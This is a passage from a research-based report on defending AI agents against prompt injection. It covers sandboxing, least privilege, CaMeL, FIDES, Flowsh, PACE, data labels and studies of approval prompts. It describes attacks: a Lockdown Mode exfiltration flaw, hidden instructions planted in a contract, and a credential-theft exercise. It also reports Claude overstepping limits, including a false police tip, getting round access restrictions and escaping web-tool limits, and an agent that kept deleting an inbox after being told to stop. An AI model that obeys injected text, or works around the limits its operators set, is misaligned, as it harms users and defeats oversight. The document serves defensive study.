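Check Point found such a route in Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can preview a web page it has written, and the preview appears in its own sandbox. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the restrictions on this preview didn't cover every window the page could open. A crafted prompt, a custom version of ChatGPT or a shared chat could use this gap to send conversation data to an attacker. In the desktop app, this could happen without a click from the user. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and Check Point published the details in November.

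### What the agent can no longer do

Without network access, the agent can still write the minutes because it already has the recording and the contract. But it can't check the supplier's current prices, look up an exchange rate mentioned on the call, or download a program to repair a damaged recording. The provider can install common programs in advance, but it can't anticipate every need.

An allowlist restores some network access, but an administrator has to take the time to decide what else each new address permits, and the agent may fail halfway through a task in the meantime. Broad entries reduce these failures but give an attacker more functions to use. A credential check doesn't inconvenience most users, although it also blocks a developer who has a good reason to use a second account from inside the sandbox.

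In Lockdown Mode on a personal account, the agent probably couldn't look up the team's addresses in a connected mailbox or send the email. The user would have to paste the minutes into a message and choose the recipients, which takes a minute or two but gives them a chance to notice the supplier on the mailing list. Someone who wants an agent to research 30 suppliers overnight loses much more, because Lockdown Mode turns off both Deep Research and agent mode. Willison quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, who thinks the protection is worth these losses for people whose position or data puts them at higher risk.

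Tight limits can also make an agent more useful. Anthropic provides a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run without asking for approval of each action. A company may be willing to let an agent work through a thousand contracts overnight if the sandbox has no connection through which the contracts could leave.

Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. Someone could keep it on in the chat that contains the contract and turn it off in another chat to search for a restaurant. The risk comes when a user turns it off in the chat with the contract because the agent couldn't send the email. If the contract contains a hidden instruction, the agent can then carry it out.

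## How are the agent's permissions limited and tied to the user's instructions?

Safeguards need to limit what the agent may do inside each service and check each action against what the user asked for, because rules on outgoing traffic can't separate a wanted email from an unwanted one when both go through the user's own mail account.

### Only the access the task needs

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions it needs for its current task. An agent writing the minutes of a call doesn't need to search old mail, delete anything or open the purchasing system. If someone on the call says "just cancel the old order", an agent without access to purchasing can record the remark but can't cancel the order.

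Granting read and write access separately helps. Anthropic points out that a company can deploy an agent far more widely if the agent can only read a database than if it can also change the live one. Some mail services have separate permissions for saving a draft and sending it, so the agent could prepare an email and leave the user to send it. Reading is still a risk, because the agent can leak private data it has read through any other tool it has.

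An agent with a user's password can do everything the user can do, for as long as the password works. A task-limited credential covers only certain services and actions, and soon expires. Claude Cowork's session tokens also carry reduced rights, and revoking one doesn't affect the user's login. Keeping the user's main credentials outside the sandbox prevents their theft, but the agent's connection to a service can still be misused. For example, if an injected instruction gets the agent to call the mail connector, the connector adds the right credential and sends the message.

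Anthropic has not settled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user and inherit the user's permissions. It suspects the answer is a mixture of the two. With a separate identity, the mail log would show which messages the agent sent, but someone would have to grant the agent access to every folder it needs.

Permissions can also become outdated when a tool changes after the user approves it. Developers can read the code of a tool installed on the user's computer and keep using the version they reviewed. But a remote connector runs on someone else's server, and its operator can change what it does at any time. Anthropic keeps reviewing the connectors in its directory, and advises treating all others as untrusted and trying them on fake data first. Such a trial is worth doing, but it can't show how the connector will behave after a later change.

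### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Least privilege doesn't help much when a task needs dangerous permissions, so a second rule of thumb is to limit which risky capabilities an agent has at the same time. One version is Willison's "lethal trifecta", from June 2025. Meta published a similar rule that autumn, the Agents Rule of Two, which Willison covered on 2 November in *Prompt injection* (2025). Under Meta's rule, an agent should have at most two of three things in one session: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the power to change something or communicate outside. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise it.

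The versions differ in the third item. Willison's covers ways for data to leave, because his concern is theft. Meta's also covers an agent that cancels an order because of an instruction in a contract, even though nobody steals anything. Bhattarai and Vu also count writing to the agent's permanent memory as an external action.

Users can apply the rule without knowing how models work, but it rules out the request for minutes. The user could split the job between one session that reads the files and can't send anything, and another that sends the email. But if an agent in the second session reads the minutes, a model that can act is again reading text that the supplier influenced. Ordinary software could instead send the minutes to addresses the user typed, which leaves no model for a hidden instruction to influence at that step. Several research designs generalise this use of ordinary software.

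### One model plans and another reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. One takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside material. The other reads the material but has no tools. It stores its answer under a name such as "summary 1", and the first model can have software display or send "summary 1" without reading the answer.

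Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains in detail, develops this idea. For the minutes, it would work roughly like this:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and a list of tools, but neither file.
2. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
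4. When a line requires understanding a file, the interpreter passes the file to the reading model, which returns its answer in a prescribed form, such as text or an email address.
5. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, with tags that record where it came from and who may see it.
6. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy. It then runs the call, refuses it or asks the user.

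The program might look like this:

```
call = read_file("call.mp4")
contract = read_file("contract.pdf")
minutes = ask_reader("Write the minutes", call, contract)
team = look_up_addresses("team")
send_email(to=team, body=minutes)
```

The program is complete before any model reads the contract, so a hidden request in the contract can't add a sixth line. *CaMeLoT* (2026) states in its summary of the design that an injection that reaches the reading model can only change the value of a variable.

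CaMeL needs the tags because an altered value can still do damage. In DeepMind's example, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document that Bob requested, and says his address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace Bob's address with their own and receive the document, even though the agent's plan hasn't changed. CaMeL's tags show that the address came from the notes, so a policy can block the email or require the user to confirm it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the design to agents that operate a screen, likewise warns that separating the two models does not by itself protect the data passing between them.

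The split can also improve privacy. The planning model's provider receives only the user's request, and the reading model can be smaller because reading is easier than planning. If the reading model is small enough to run on the user's computer, the file never has to leave that computer. Running it locally is easier for a contract than for a 40-minute video.

Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure on AgentDojo than simpler defences such as marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request, with a modest loss of usefulness.

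Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's policies caused a larger drop in task completion when they reran it on the banking tasks. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. The 48 runs cover only 16 different tasks, so the completion rates are rough, but a second model showed a similar drop.

Across the two models, five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs with the policies off, and none in 588 with them on. Planning before reading therefore provided most of the protection in this test. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that no sensible plan for the task would include, such as a money transfer when the user had asked for a summary of recent transactions. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew the policies were off would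 leave the plan alone and tamper with the values.

### The rule for data labels

CaMeL's tags are a form of data label, a tag that software keeps on a piece of data to record its source and who may see it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the rule for combining labels and built it into a Microsoft system called FIDES. Each piece of data *x* has two labels. I(*x*) is either trusted or untrusted, and R(*x*) is the set of people who may read it. For a result *y* made from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

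- I(*y*) is trusted only if every I(*x*ₖ) is trusted.
- R(*y*) = R(*x*₁) ∩ R(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ R(*x*ₙ), so only people who may read every input may read the result.

The result is therefore only as trusted as its least trusted input and at least as secret as its most secret one. Anything a model writes also inherits the labels of its whole context, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced it.

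Software then checks two conditions before a tool call, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls "trusted action" and "permitted flow". For an email, they are:

- Trusted action: the decision to send the email, and the recipient's address, depend only on trusted data.
- Permitted flow: every recipient is in R(*body*), the set of people who may read the text.

Suppose the supplier's contract contains a bank account number and a hidden request to email that number to a stranger. The supplier was not on the recorded call. Sensible labels would be:

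| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Yes | Anyone |
| Team addresses from the company directory | Yes | User and team |
| Recording of the call | No | User and team |
| Contract, including the account number | No | User, team and supplier |
| Minutes, made from the recording and the contract | No | User and team |

The minutes combine the two files, so the supplier may not see them, although the supplier wrote one of the two. The two conditions would treat four possible emails as follows:

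| Email | Trusted action | Permitted flow | Result if both are required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to the team, as the user asked | Yes | Yes | Sent |
| Account number to the stranger, as the contract asks | No | No | Refused |
| Account number to the supplier, because the contract asks | No | Yes | Refused |
| Minutes to a mailing list the user chose, which includes the supplier | Yes | No | Refused |

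An agent that reads the contract itself could send the second and third emails. CaMeL's planner would never write them into the program, because it doesn't receive the hidden request.

The software allows the first email only because the trust condition doesn't cover the body. If the condition covered every argument of the tool call, the software would block the email, because the minutes in its body are made from untrusted files. FIDES can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message.

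The fourth email is the user's own mistake. Some systems run a call if it meets either condition, on the assumption that a decision free of outside influence is what the user wanted. This is convenient when the user does mean to share something, but here it would send the team's frank remarks about prices to the supplier.

FIDES also lets the planner get limited information about untrusted data without reading it. For example, the planner can query the reading model about whether an email contains a meeting request and accept only yes or no. An attacker can make the answer wrong, but a yes or no cannot contain an instruction or an address.

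### Labels that software loses

A label protects data only as long as the software keeps it attached. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes dropped the label. If a program inserted an untrusted value into a sentence, the whole sentence counted as trusted, so a payment instruction containing the supplier's account number could pass as trusted.

CaMeL can also leak data through a step that the program skips, because it changes a variable's label only if a line that changes the variable runs. If a program compares a secret price with a limit and records the answer by leaving a variable unchanged, the variable keeps its public label. An email that depends on the variable then reveals to the recipient whether the price was above the limit. Retrying failed plans can leak data too, because CaMeL does this in a loop that doesn't track labels. Whether the policy blocked an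 attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret bit by bit.

An attacker can exploit the last two leaks only if the planner writes a program with the right structure, which is hard to arrange when the planner hasn't read the attacker's text. Garby and colleagues built an alternative called Randori, which runs on an interpreter with computer-checked proofs that rule out this kind of flaw. The proofs assume that developers labelled the data correctly.

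### What enforcement costs

Costa and colleagues found that 152 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when its policy checks were off and none when they were on. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels were guaranteed to be correct. This let them test the policy checks without labelling errors, but a company labelling its own files can't count on getting every label right.

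The checks cost a good deal of usefulness. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked:

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

The ordinary agent does worse because a single untrusted email makes its entire context untrusted. FIDES keeps the context trusted by putting the email in a variable, but GPT-4o often confused the variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are long out of date, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes, but they still can't complete tasks that the policy forbids.

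*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies labels to shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict because one short command can start many programs. It tracks which files and internet addresses a command opens and combines their labels. It holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command passes the policy check, and checks each network request before sending it. The labels stay on the files, so if the agent saves notes on the contract today, a session next month will still treat them as untrusted.

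The test used GPT-6.2 Sol, a current model, and assumed that once the model had read the injected text, the attacker controlled everything it wrote. All 51 attacks succeeded in an unrestricted sandbox, and none of 40 succeeded with Flowsh. More persuasive wording would not have changed these results, because the attacker was already assumed to control the model's output.

Flowsh completed 59% of its runs on office tasks when no one could approve exceptions, compared with 94% in the unrestricted sandbox. It completed all 24 runs in which the inputs were entirely trusted or entirely public, but only 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted and private data, as the request for minutes does. When a person who always made the right decision reviewed blocked actions, Flowsh completed 21 of those 27. Much of its usefulness therefore depends on how well real users make these decisions.

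### PACE checks each call against the request

CaMeL fixes the plan in advance, which is awkward when the next step depends on what the agent finds. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent plan as it goes and checks every tool call just before it runs.

Software first turns the user's request into a set of permissions, with limits on purpose, files, recipients, cost and time. For the minutes, these might let the agent read the two files and send one email to the team. The software derives the permissions from the user's message alone, so nothing in the contract can extend them.

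When the agent proposes a call, PACE freezes the call's details, lists the effects it would have, and then runs two checks. The first compares those effects with the permissions. The second uses a record of earlier calls to trace whether private data or untrusted text could have reached an unsafe action. If so, PACE looks for a place to cut that path, usually by blocking the call.

The next table compares PACE with CaMeL on AgentDojo. Each cell gives the success rate of the most effective group of attacks, followed by the score on ordinary tasks.

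| Model under attack | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48% / 63% | 0.3% / 35% | 0% / 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% / 76% | 28% / 60% | 5% / 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% / 74% | 36% / 57% | 8% / 72% |

PACE has the better figures in every row. On AgentDyn, another benchmark, CaMeL completed at most 3.75% of the tasks and PACE completed 61% to 74%. CaMeL does far worse in these tests than in Garby and colleagues' reruns, where hardly any attacks succeeded, but the reruns used different models and attacks, and perhaps different policies. Researchers also often tune a rival's system less carefully than their own, so the comparison between PACE and CaMeL is less reliable than the one between PACE and no defence.

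Li and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee for a strict version of PACE, but they tested a looser one, in which a call blocked by the tracing check can still run if the permission check approves it. This exception matters a great deal for usefulness, because tracing alone blocks too much. In an experiment on a sample of the AgentDojo cases, tracing alone stopped every attack but cut the task score from 77% to 14%. The permission check alone also stopped every attack and kept the score at 65%. Tying actions to the user's request therefore seems to provide most of the benefit.

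The researchers also let an automated attacker revise its attempts against 30 targets that the user's request did not authorise. It succeeded on 21 without a defence and on none with PACE. With only 30 targets, the attacker's true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%. PACE did worse on one other benchmark, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 31% of the time.

PACE detects private data that has been copied or encoded in a standard way, but can miss data that has been paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. Minutes paraphrase a meeting, so software that searches the email for passages from the call might find nothing.

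### Tasks that take their orders from a file

The trusted-action rule treats the user as the only source of instructions and files as only data. But people often want an agent to follow instructions in a file, such as paying a bill as the invoice says or carrying out the action items from a call. Costa and colleagues found that in about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks, but only 5% of its office tasks, the right steps depended on what the agent read. FIDES blocked many of the banking tasks, as it was designed to, because reading the file made the context untrusted.

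Randori lets the planner declare in advance that it will accept certain untrusted data for certain actions. These declarations raised the number of completed banking runs from 30 to 36 out of 48 with one model and from 26 to 31 with another. They also allowed the only two attacks that succeeded in 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the declaration, Randori would have blocked the payment whether or not the file was genuine.

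Garby and colleagues asked CaMeL, with its policies turned off, to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The planner wrote a program that could turn any instruction in the file into the matching tool call. The plan was fixed in advance, as the design requires, but whoever wrote the file could still control the agent's tool calls.

A safer compromise is to have the reading model choose from a short list of permitted tasks. FIDES can do this with tasks such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email. An attacker could then trigger the wrong task but not add a new one. For action items from a call, the list might include creating a reminder but not placing an order.

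False data is harder to deal with because it need not break any rule. Suppose the account number in the contract belongs to a criminal. The agent copies it into the minutes and sends them to the team, who are allowed to see it. Every check passes, and a colleague pays the wrong account. Costa and colleagues give a milder example, in which an email contains an instruction for the reading model to return an empty summary. A policy could require trusted text in the message body as well, but then the agent couldn't send minutes at all. Showing people the label would help. A colleague who sees a note that the number came from the supplier's PDF and hasn't been checked might phone the supplier before paying.

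### Who writes the policies

Someone has to decide which sources to trust and who may read what. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), developers assign FIDES policies to tools and their outputs by hand. CaMeL's creators acknowledge that users must write its policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he struggles to think such policies through himself and hopes for good defaults and a clear interface.

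Some defaults can come from existing information. Costa and colleagues suggest treating the sender and recipients of an email as its permitted readers. Similarly, access to a recorded meeting could default to the people on the invitation list, and access to a document could follow its sharing settings. These defaults would carry over any mistakes in the original choices. If someone once shared the contract with anyone who has the link, the label would allow the agent to send it to anyone.

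Flowsh uses cautious defaults. Its example configuration treats unlabeled files as untrusted and readable only by the user, and treats data from the internet as untrusted unless it comes from a software package store. These defaults reduce the harm from a forgotten label but block more legitimate work. PACE needs a description of every tool's effects, and Li and colleagues prepared policies for each benchmark before the final runs. A company would have to do comparable work for its own tools.

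Writing a policy takes much less work if the agent has only one job. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a 2025 paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, which recommends deliberately designing agents so that they can't take on arbitrary tasks. For example, the developer of a service that writes meeting minutes could set one rule, that minutes go only to people invited to the meeting, and no customer would have to write a policy.

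### One label for forty minutes of speech

FIDES can label each field of an email separately, so a subject line can be untrusted while the date is trusted. A recording has no such fields. Flowsh gives every file a single label and treats the whole file as read as soon as a program opens it.

If a call has a single trust label, the agent must treat everyone on it alike. If the call is labelled untrusted, the agent can't act on the user's own spoken request to send out the new prices. If it is labelled trusted, a guest who says "cancel the order" has the same authority as the user. Images have the same problem, because one frame may show the team's own slide next to a chat message from an outsider, and a single label has to cover both.

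Finer labels would require knowing who is speaking before the model interprets the words. A separate channel for each participant would show this, but Google's conversion merges the channels. Any names the model adds afterwards come from a model that has read an untrusted recording, so under the label rule they are untrusted too and can't authorise anything. Matching voices against samples would be better evidence, unless the voice was cloned. Signed media records could show which device made a recording, but not whose instructions the agent should follow.

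The October 2026 audio survey by Wang and colleagues finds that controls on agents' actions rarely take into account who spoke, whether the person was addressing the agent, or what that person had the right to request. Researchers usually study how to pick out the intended speaker, detect fake voices and limit tool calls in separate projects. Even when software identifies the speaker, that information may be lost when speech is converted to text, before the software that authorises actions can use it.

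Wang and colleagues describe permission as a decision with four inputs: the speaker, the person or device being addressed, the requested action and the situation. A mistake about any of them can lead the agent to do something the user didn't authorise. For example, the agent may correctly recognise the user's voice but miss that the user was talking to a colleague. For an uploaded call, it is safer to treat the whole recording as untrusted and accept only instructions that the user types. The user then has to type out any request made aloud on the call, which takes a few seconds for one email but becomes tedious after a meeting with twenty action items.

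## Does asking the user for approval prevent harmful actions?

Asking the user for approval prevents some harmful actions, but it is a poor main defence because users often approve actions they should refuse. An approval prompt pauses the agent before an action and asks the user to allow or refuse it. In the Flowsh test, a reviewer who always decided correctly let the agent finish most of the tasks that its rules had blocked. But in two recent studies, people approved between about a quarter and two-thirds of the actions that broke their instructions or went beyond them, depending on how the software asked.

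### How people respond to repeated prompts

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a shell command or use the network. Anthropic expected developers to be able to judge these requests because they run similar commands themselves. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they get more of them. Users approved about 93% of the prompts.

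A 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. Experiments in which the researchers know which requests should be approved are better evidence.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 US residents who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 11 necessary actions and seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. For another group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The last group set rules in advance for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

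| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 60% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| A model first, then the user | 54% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

In the model-first group, the model passed all seven unrequested actions to the user, so every failure was a human approval. In the group with rules, people set 81% of the rules to "ask" and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. That rate partly reflects who was asked, since anyone who had chosen "never" got no prompt. But 31 of the 35 people chose "ask" for spending, and they still approved unrequested purchases far more often than people who had to decide on every action. The rules group's shortfall against the people who decided on every action remained significant after statistical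 correction, but its shortfall against the model-first group did not.

People did distinguish between actions. Among those who decided every time, 88% let the agent phone the airport, 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some people may have wanted what they approved, since a traveller might be glad of a $12 insurance policy they hadn't requested. People also had no real money or files at risk.

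Eighteen prompts in a few minutes also leave little time for fatigue to build up. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on a mode that allows every action, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of which may overlap with the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. All 290 reports involved damage, so they can't show how often prompts prevented it.

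Anthropic also found that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often. They seem to prefer watching for signs of trouble to judging each step. This can work when an agent spends an hour writing a program, because the developer can stop it and repair the damage, but stopping an agent doesn't undo an email it has already sent. Anthropic adds that noticing when an agent is going wrong takes skill, and gets harder as commands become more complex or several agents work at once.

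### What the prompt should show

A useful approval prompt shows the action, its destination and the data involved. For the minutes, it should show the full text, any attachments and every recipient's address, with outsiders clearly marked. A prompt that only mentions emailing the minutes to "the team" would hide the fact that the mailing list includes a supplier. The software should take these details from the tool call, because the agent's description may be wrong. If any detail changes after the user approves, the software should request approval again.

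An approval request can describe an action accurately and still not give the user enough information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

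Hossain and colleagues tested four prompts on 80 volunteers, 20 for each prompt. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which would have broken the user's original instruction.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
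| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version states that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and it links to the steps that support this. Most of the improvement in the table came from giving people the facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be chance, since the plausible range runs from 20 percentage points fewer wrong approvals to 4 more. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each of the last two versions.

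The volunteers also had unusually good reason to be suspicious, because half the requests were bad. A user who has approved 500 harmless emails from an agent will probably read the next one less carefully.

### Ranking actions by harm and reversibility

Agents can ask less often if their software ranks actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement. The software first refuses anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything on a low-risk list, and asks a person about the rest. The ranking depends on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage it could do. For work on the recorded call and the contract, it might look like this:

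| Action | Can the user undo it? | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| Read the two files | There is nothing to undo unless the data later leaks | Allow for these files only |
| Draft the minutes | Yes | Allow |
| Change a shared document | Yes, if the service keeps earlier versions | Allow, and keep the earlier version |
| Send the minutes | Usually not | Ask, showing every recipient |
| Pay the supplier | Sometimes, with the bank's help | Ask, and cap the amount |
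| Delete the recording | Only if it goes to a recycle bin | Use the bin, and refuse permanent deletion |

An action's position in such a table depends on its details. Sending the minutes to one colleague is less risky than sending them to the supplier, though the agent uses the same tool for both. Reading comes first because it changes nothing, but reading a colleague's private messages may do harm even if the agent never passes them on.

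Someone also has to sort thousands of tools into these groups. Yan tested whether the model Claude Sonnet 5 could do this from the developers' descriptions. Under a user's "never" rule, the software would have failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden group and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Passing uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The test used honest descriptions, so a malicious tool with a misleading description might escape the rule more often. The model also classified each tool without considering what a particular call would do.

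Software outside the model has to enforce the ranking. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

### Alternatives to a yes-or-no question

An agent can leave the email as a draft for the user to send from the mail program, where they can see the actual message and recipient list. Some people will still send it without reading it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, notes that LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets users approve, edit or reject an action. By editing the action, the user can remove the supplier from the recipient list and approve the rest. Devin, a coding agent, lets users comment on its plan before it starts.

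A refusal can also be ambiguous. If a user refuses a command that deletes the old recording, an agent might look for a different command with the same result. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend letting users say whether they reject one action or the whole approach. They also advise against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may reflect fatigue. For example, approving ten deletions in a row before a deadline doesn't mean the user would approve another next month.

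Approving several actions together reduces interruptions. After a meeting with twenty action items, the agent could show all twenty proposed reminders on one page. This suits small, similar actions, but a bad item is easy to miss among nineteen good ones. If the user approves everything at the end, the agent may by then have built an hour's work on an early mistake. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task.

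In a trial run, software shows what an action would do without doing it. The user might get a list of the 40 recordings the agent plans to rename, which is easier to judge than the command that would rename them. The real run can still differ if files change in the meantime. Having the agent work on a copy avoids this, because the user approves changes already made to the copy, as in Docker's private-copy mode.

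Spending limits restrict the loss when both the agent and the user are fooled. An attacker can get around a limit on each payment by getting the agent to make many small payments, so there should also be a daily or monthly limit. Even then, an agent with a daily limit of $200 can lose $200 every day until someone checks the account.

Undo works only if the user notices the mistake in time. A mail program that holds each message for a minute before sending it helps only if the user spots the supplier's name within that minute. A service that keeps deleted files for 30 days gives the user more time. Undo can't reverse a disclosure once the supplier has read a price.

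### Checking actions automatically

The largest reported reduction in approval prompts came from sandboxing. After Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, the agent could do most of its work inside it without asking, and prompts fell by 84%.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier judges commands in place of the user. Anthropic reports that it catches about 83% of overeager actions, meaning ones that go beyond what the user asked for, before they run. It blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, so it rarely disturbs ordinary work. Because about one in six overeager actions still gets through, Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a replacement for it. The 83% figure applies to an agent that is too eager to finish its job, and may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the classifier.

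Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that records which files went into each new file and compares the result of an action with the user's instruction. When the monitor could block actions with no person involved, the number of malicious runs that ended in a forbidden action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one model, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model also completed four fewer of the 120 legitimate tasks. Both models were small and are now old. The monitor also needs a complete record of what the agent has done. When part of the record was missing and the monitor blocked every uncertain case, the agent completed only 77% of the legitimate tasks.

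Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a person, with a note of what is missing. Yan's results show the weakness of this arrangement, since the automatic check flagged every unrequested action but people then approved 46% of them.

### When the user has unknowingly asked for the harm

An approval prompt can reveal a difference between what the user wants and what the agent is about to do. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise with the stolen cloud credentials, the two matched, because the employee had pasted in the emailed text as their own request.

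Claude committed the theft in 24 of 25 runs, but all 24 thefts came from that same text, so the result shows how reliably Claude followed one set of instructions, not how often employees fall for such emails.

Showing the user's original instruction next to the approval button wouldn't have helped, because that instruction was the attacker's. PACE would have had the same problem, since it derives the agent's permissions from the user's message. A data label naming the employee as the only permitted reader of the credentials could still have stopped the theft, unless the system waived this check for commands from the user.

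A prompt warning that the next step would send a cloud password outside the company might have made the employee hesitate, but the exercise measured what Claude did and didn't test better prompts. Even a clear warning might fail, because a person who trusts the sender has already decided that the steps are legitimate, and the email can say that a permission request will appear and is normal. Limits on folders and outgoing traffic work regardless of what the user believes.

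The text remained dangerous after the exercise. When the researchers posted it in Anthropic's internal chat, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read the chat. They added a unique marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

A supplier could use the same approach with the contract. The covering email might include a helpful-looking prompt for summarising the document, and if the user pasted it in, the agent would treat the supplier's instructions as the user's own.

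### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. The cases came from tests and from Anthropic's own use of its models, and none arose from a user's recording, image or document. They still show what an agent may do when its instructions don't cover a situation.

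In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it might have information and had seen someone matching the description nearby, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

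The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it. They called the delay "unacceptable".

In other cases Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its web tool. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it can't complete a task as given. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier. It has still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring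 can reliably catch such behaviour.

The false tip shows the weakness of a list of forbidden actions. The list covered logins and purchases but not a harmless-looking form. A broader rule against sending anything to an outside party without permission would have covered the tip, because it is based on the action's effect. The persistence cases suggest that the agent's software should enforce such a rule, since a model may try to get around a written restriction.

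Approval also depends on someone being there to give it. The test was automated, so an approval prompt would have had to wait for a person or stop the run. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records afterwards. By August it had built a classifier for its cybersecurity tests that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Stopping is reasonable in a test, where an unfinished run does little harm. For a user waiting for meeting minutes, holding the email as a draft would be better.

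### Rare steps that nobody can undo

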